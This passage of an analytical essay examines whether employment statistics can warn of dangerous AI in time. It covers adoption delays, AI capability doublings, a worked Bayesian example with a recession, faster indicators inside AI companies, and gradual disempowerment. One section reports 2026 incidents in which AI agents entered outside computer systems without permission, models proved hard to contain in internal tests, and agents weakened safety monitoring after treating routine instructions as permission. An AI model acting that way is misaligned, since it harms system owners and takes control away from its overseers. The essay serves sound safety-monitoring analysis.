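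The figure of ten months to wide use comes from the software company that doubled its engineers' pull requests between June 2025 and April 2026. Most employers would probably take longer, because that company had set out to use AI as much as possible. The figure of three more months assumes that wide use also took ten months in call centers, where worldwide employment peaked in December 2023, 13 months after ChatGPT's launch. Rising interest rates may have contributed to that peak, and employment didn't fall year over year until about late 2024.

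Payroll firms publish within a month or two, while the official figures for 2025 came out in May 2026.

The total is 18 months for payroll data and 28 months for the official survey. Both are probably too short. The table allows only 15 months between a model's release and the first payroll figures, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the best-known evidence of job losses among young workers in 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. AI agents could shorten the delay by doing some of the work of adoption, such as connecting a model to a company's records.

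### How much better AI gets in the meantime

The time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, gives a rough idea of how much AI would improve during these delays. The number of doublings is the delay divided by the doubling time:

| Doubling time | During 18 months | During 28 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's recent trend) | 5.0 doublings, or 32 times | 7.8 doublings, or about 220 times |
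| 5 months (OpenAI's delegated research tasks) | 3.6 doublings, or 12 times | 5.6 doublings, or about 49 times |
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019–25) | 2.6 doublings, or 6 times | 4.0 doublings, or 16 times |

The middle row is a rough estimate from OpenAI's records of delegated tasks. Lines through the success rates for March and October 2026 reach 50% at about 0.8 and 2.2 hours, which implies a doubling every five months.

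On METR's recent trend, an AI that could do a week's work when the company built it would have successors that could do more than four years' work by the time the official survey showed the job losses. That is far beyond anything METR can measure. Naam doubts such extrapolations, partly because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. This estimate of growth depends on the doubling time, which is more reliable than the exact length of today's horizon. But ErnestScribbler notes that the true doubling time would be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and nobody outside METR can check whether it did.

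A marker occupation must therefore require much less ability than the danger it warns of. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 500 hours, or about three months of work, and an observer wants six months' notice from payroll data. AI must then be able to automate the marker occupation 24 months before it becomes dangerous. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every five months, it would be able to do tasks of about 18 hours at that point. With METR's recent doubling time, the figure is only about 5 hours. Recent models have already passed both levels in METR's tests. Automation of a job that requires only such short tasks is weaker evidence that AI will soon manage 500-hour tasks, so an earlier signal is also less specific.

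### Internal models and the incidents of 2026

Some dangerous abilities have already appeared before any matching change in employment. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, the timeline would stop at its first row, and employment elsewhere might never reflect what those models could do. Christiano's 5% was for hoarding by companies or governments that wanted to stay ahead, but withholding models for safety would have the same effect on the signal.

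AI agents also entered outside computer systems without permission during 2026. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Meta and Google. According to ABC News, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases after taking routine instructions as permission.

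Employment data gave no warning of this. The latest official occupational figures available that summer were for 2025, when the number of software developers was still growing. The danger from AI breaking into computer systems and weakening oversight has therefore come before the employment changes that were supposed to warn of it.

People did not permanently lose control of the AI in any of these cases, so the point of no return could still be far off. The incidents are examples of what Kokotajlo calls warning shots, smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one. They are much more direct evidence than job losses, but they warn people only once they are disclosed. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June and that the government didn't find out until September.

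### A worked example with a recession

Even a signal that arrives in time can be wrong. How much an observer should learn from it depends on the likelihood ratio, as it does for marker occupations. This ratio is how many times more likely the change is if AI has the dangerous ability than if it lacks it. Multiplying the old odds that AI has the ability by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an observer watches for a 5% fall in the number of project managers within a year, as a sign that AI can run long projects without supervision. All of these figures are invented:

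- The observer starts with a 20% chance that AI has the ability.
- The chance of a recession in any year is 15%, whether or not AI has the ability.
- Without a recession, the chance of the fall is 30% if AI has the ability and 5% if it doesn't.
- In a recession, it is 70% if AI has the ability and 60% if it doesn't.

The 30% is low because of the delays described above. Here is what would happen in 1,000 such years:

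| Outcome | AI has the ability | AI lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs fall, no recession | 51 | 34 |
| Jobs fall, recession | 21 | 72 |
| Jobs hold | 128 | 694 |
| **Total** | **200** | **800** |

Jobs fall in 72 of the 200 years in which AI has the ability, or 36%, and in 106 of the other 800, or about 13%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, so a fall in jobs raises the observer's estimate that AI has the ability from 20% to 40%. More than half of the alarms are false, and recessions cause about two thirds of the false ones.

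Checking for a recession makes the signal much more useful. If there is no recession, the ratio is 6, and a fall in project manager jobs raises the estimate to 60%. In a recession, the ratio is only about 1.2, and the same fall raises the estimate only slightly, to 23%. Comparing project managers with similar occupations whose work AI can't yet do would help in the same way, because a recession should affect both.

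The missed warnings are harder to fix. In 128 of the 200 years when AI has the ability, project managers keep their jobs, and the observer's estimate of the chance that AI has the ability falls from 20% to 16%. Waiting longer would catch more of these cases, but AI would keep improving in the meantime. An observer should still consider taking precautions after such a year, because at 16% they are worthwhile if failing to take them when they're needed would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as taking them unnecessarily.

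### Faster indicators

Other indicators would appear much sooner than job losses. This table uses the same example, in which a company develops the model in December 2026:

| Indicator | Earliest date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signs inside AI companies | December 2026 | Companies choose what to disclose |
| Tests of released models | March 2027 | Test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Usage records | About June 2027 | They cover one company's customers |
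| Monthly payrolls | June 2028 | Recessions and offshoring also move them |
| Official occupational survey | April 2029 | It is too slow |

Usage records would give warning a year before the payroll data, assuming that some customers try the model on the new work soon after its release and that the company publishes its figures within three months. They would still miss any model that a company did not release.

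Toner and colleagues list seven signs to look for inside AI companies:

- how they divide research spending among staff, computing power and AI agents;
- which researchers and engineers they hire or lay off;
- how large and sophisticated the tasks are that they delegate to AI;
- whether people keep finding new kinds of research work that AI can't do;
- how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones;
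- how fast their training methods are improving;
- what their researchers think is happening.

They rate the size of delegated tasks, the speed of progress and researchers' impressions as especially valuable, but not hiring and layoffs. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring research scientists might expect to automate the engineers' work soon. But if automation came quickly, it could sideline people well before the company changed its hiring. Employment is therefore a slow indicator even inside the companies that automate first.

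One of these signs has arguably given a warning already. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The threshold is met, roughly, when overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's investigation of Anthropic as evidence that the company has already crossed it. But METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the company could be well short of it.

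How useful signs like this are depends on how open companies are. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders rely almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that recent transparency laws in California and the European Union did little to cover these indicators. Even METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Companies could give governments the sensitive details and the public a more general report. Strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to release.

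Better data might not settle the argument either. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people who expect slow progress can call it a basic limit, while those who expect fast progress can call it a software problem that someone will soon fix. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, and then to proposing ideas and setting research strategy. Evidence about the last stage may appear only shortly before full automation, so how quickly AI moves through the earlier stages may be the best available clue.

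### When automation is itself the danger

Job loss could be a danger in itself as well as a sign of other dangers. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this possibility "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies respond to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and people who can strike or refuse an order have leverage. If AI did that work, institutions could drift away from what people want without any AI breaking a rule or escaping control. The order of automation would directly affect this danger. A government that automated its soldiers, police and civil servants first would depend much less on its citizens even if nearly everyone else still had a job, whereas automating shop work first would eliminate more jobs but leave that check on power in place. An observer tracking this danger should weight occupations by how much leverage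 they give people, and the employment order would then measure the danger as it grew. The delay in the statistics would still matter, because by the time people could see the change, they would have less power to reverse it.
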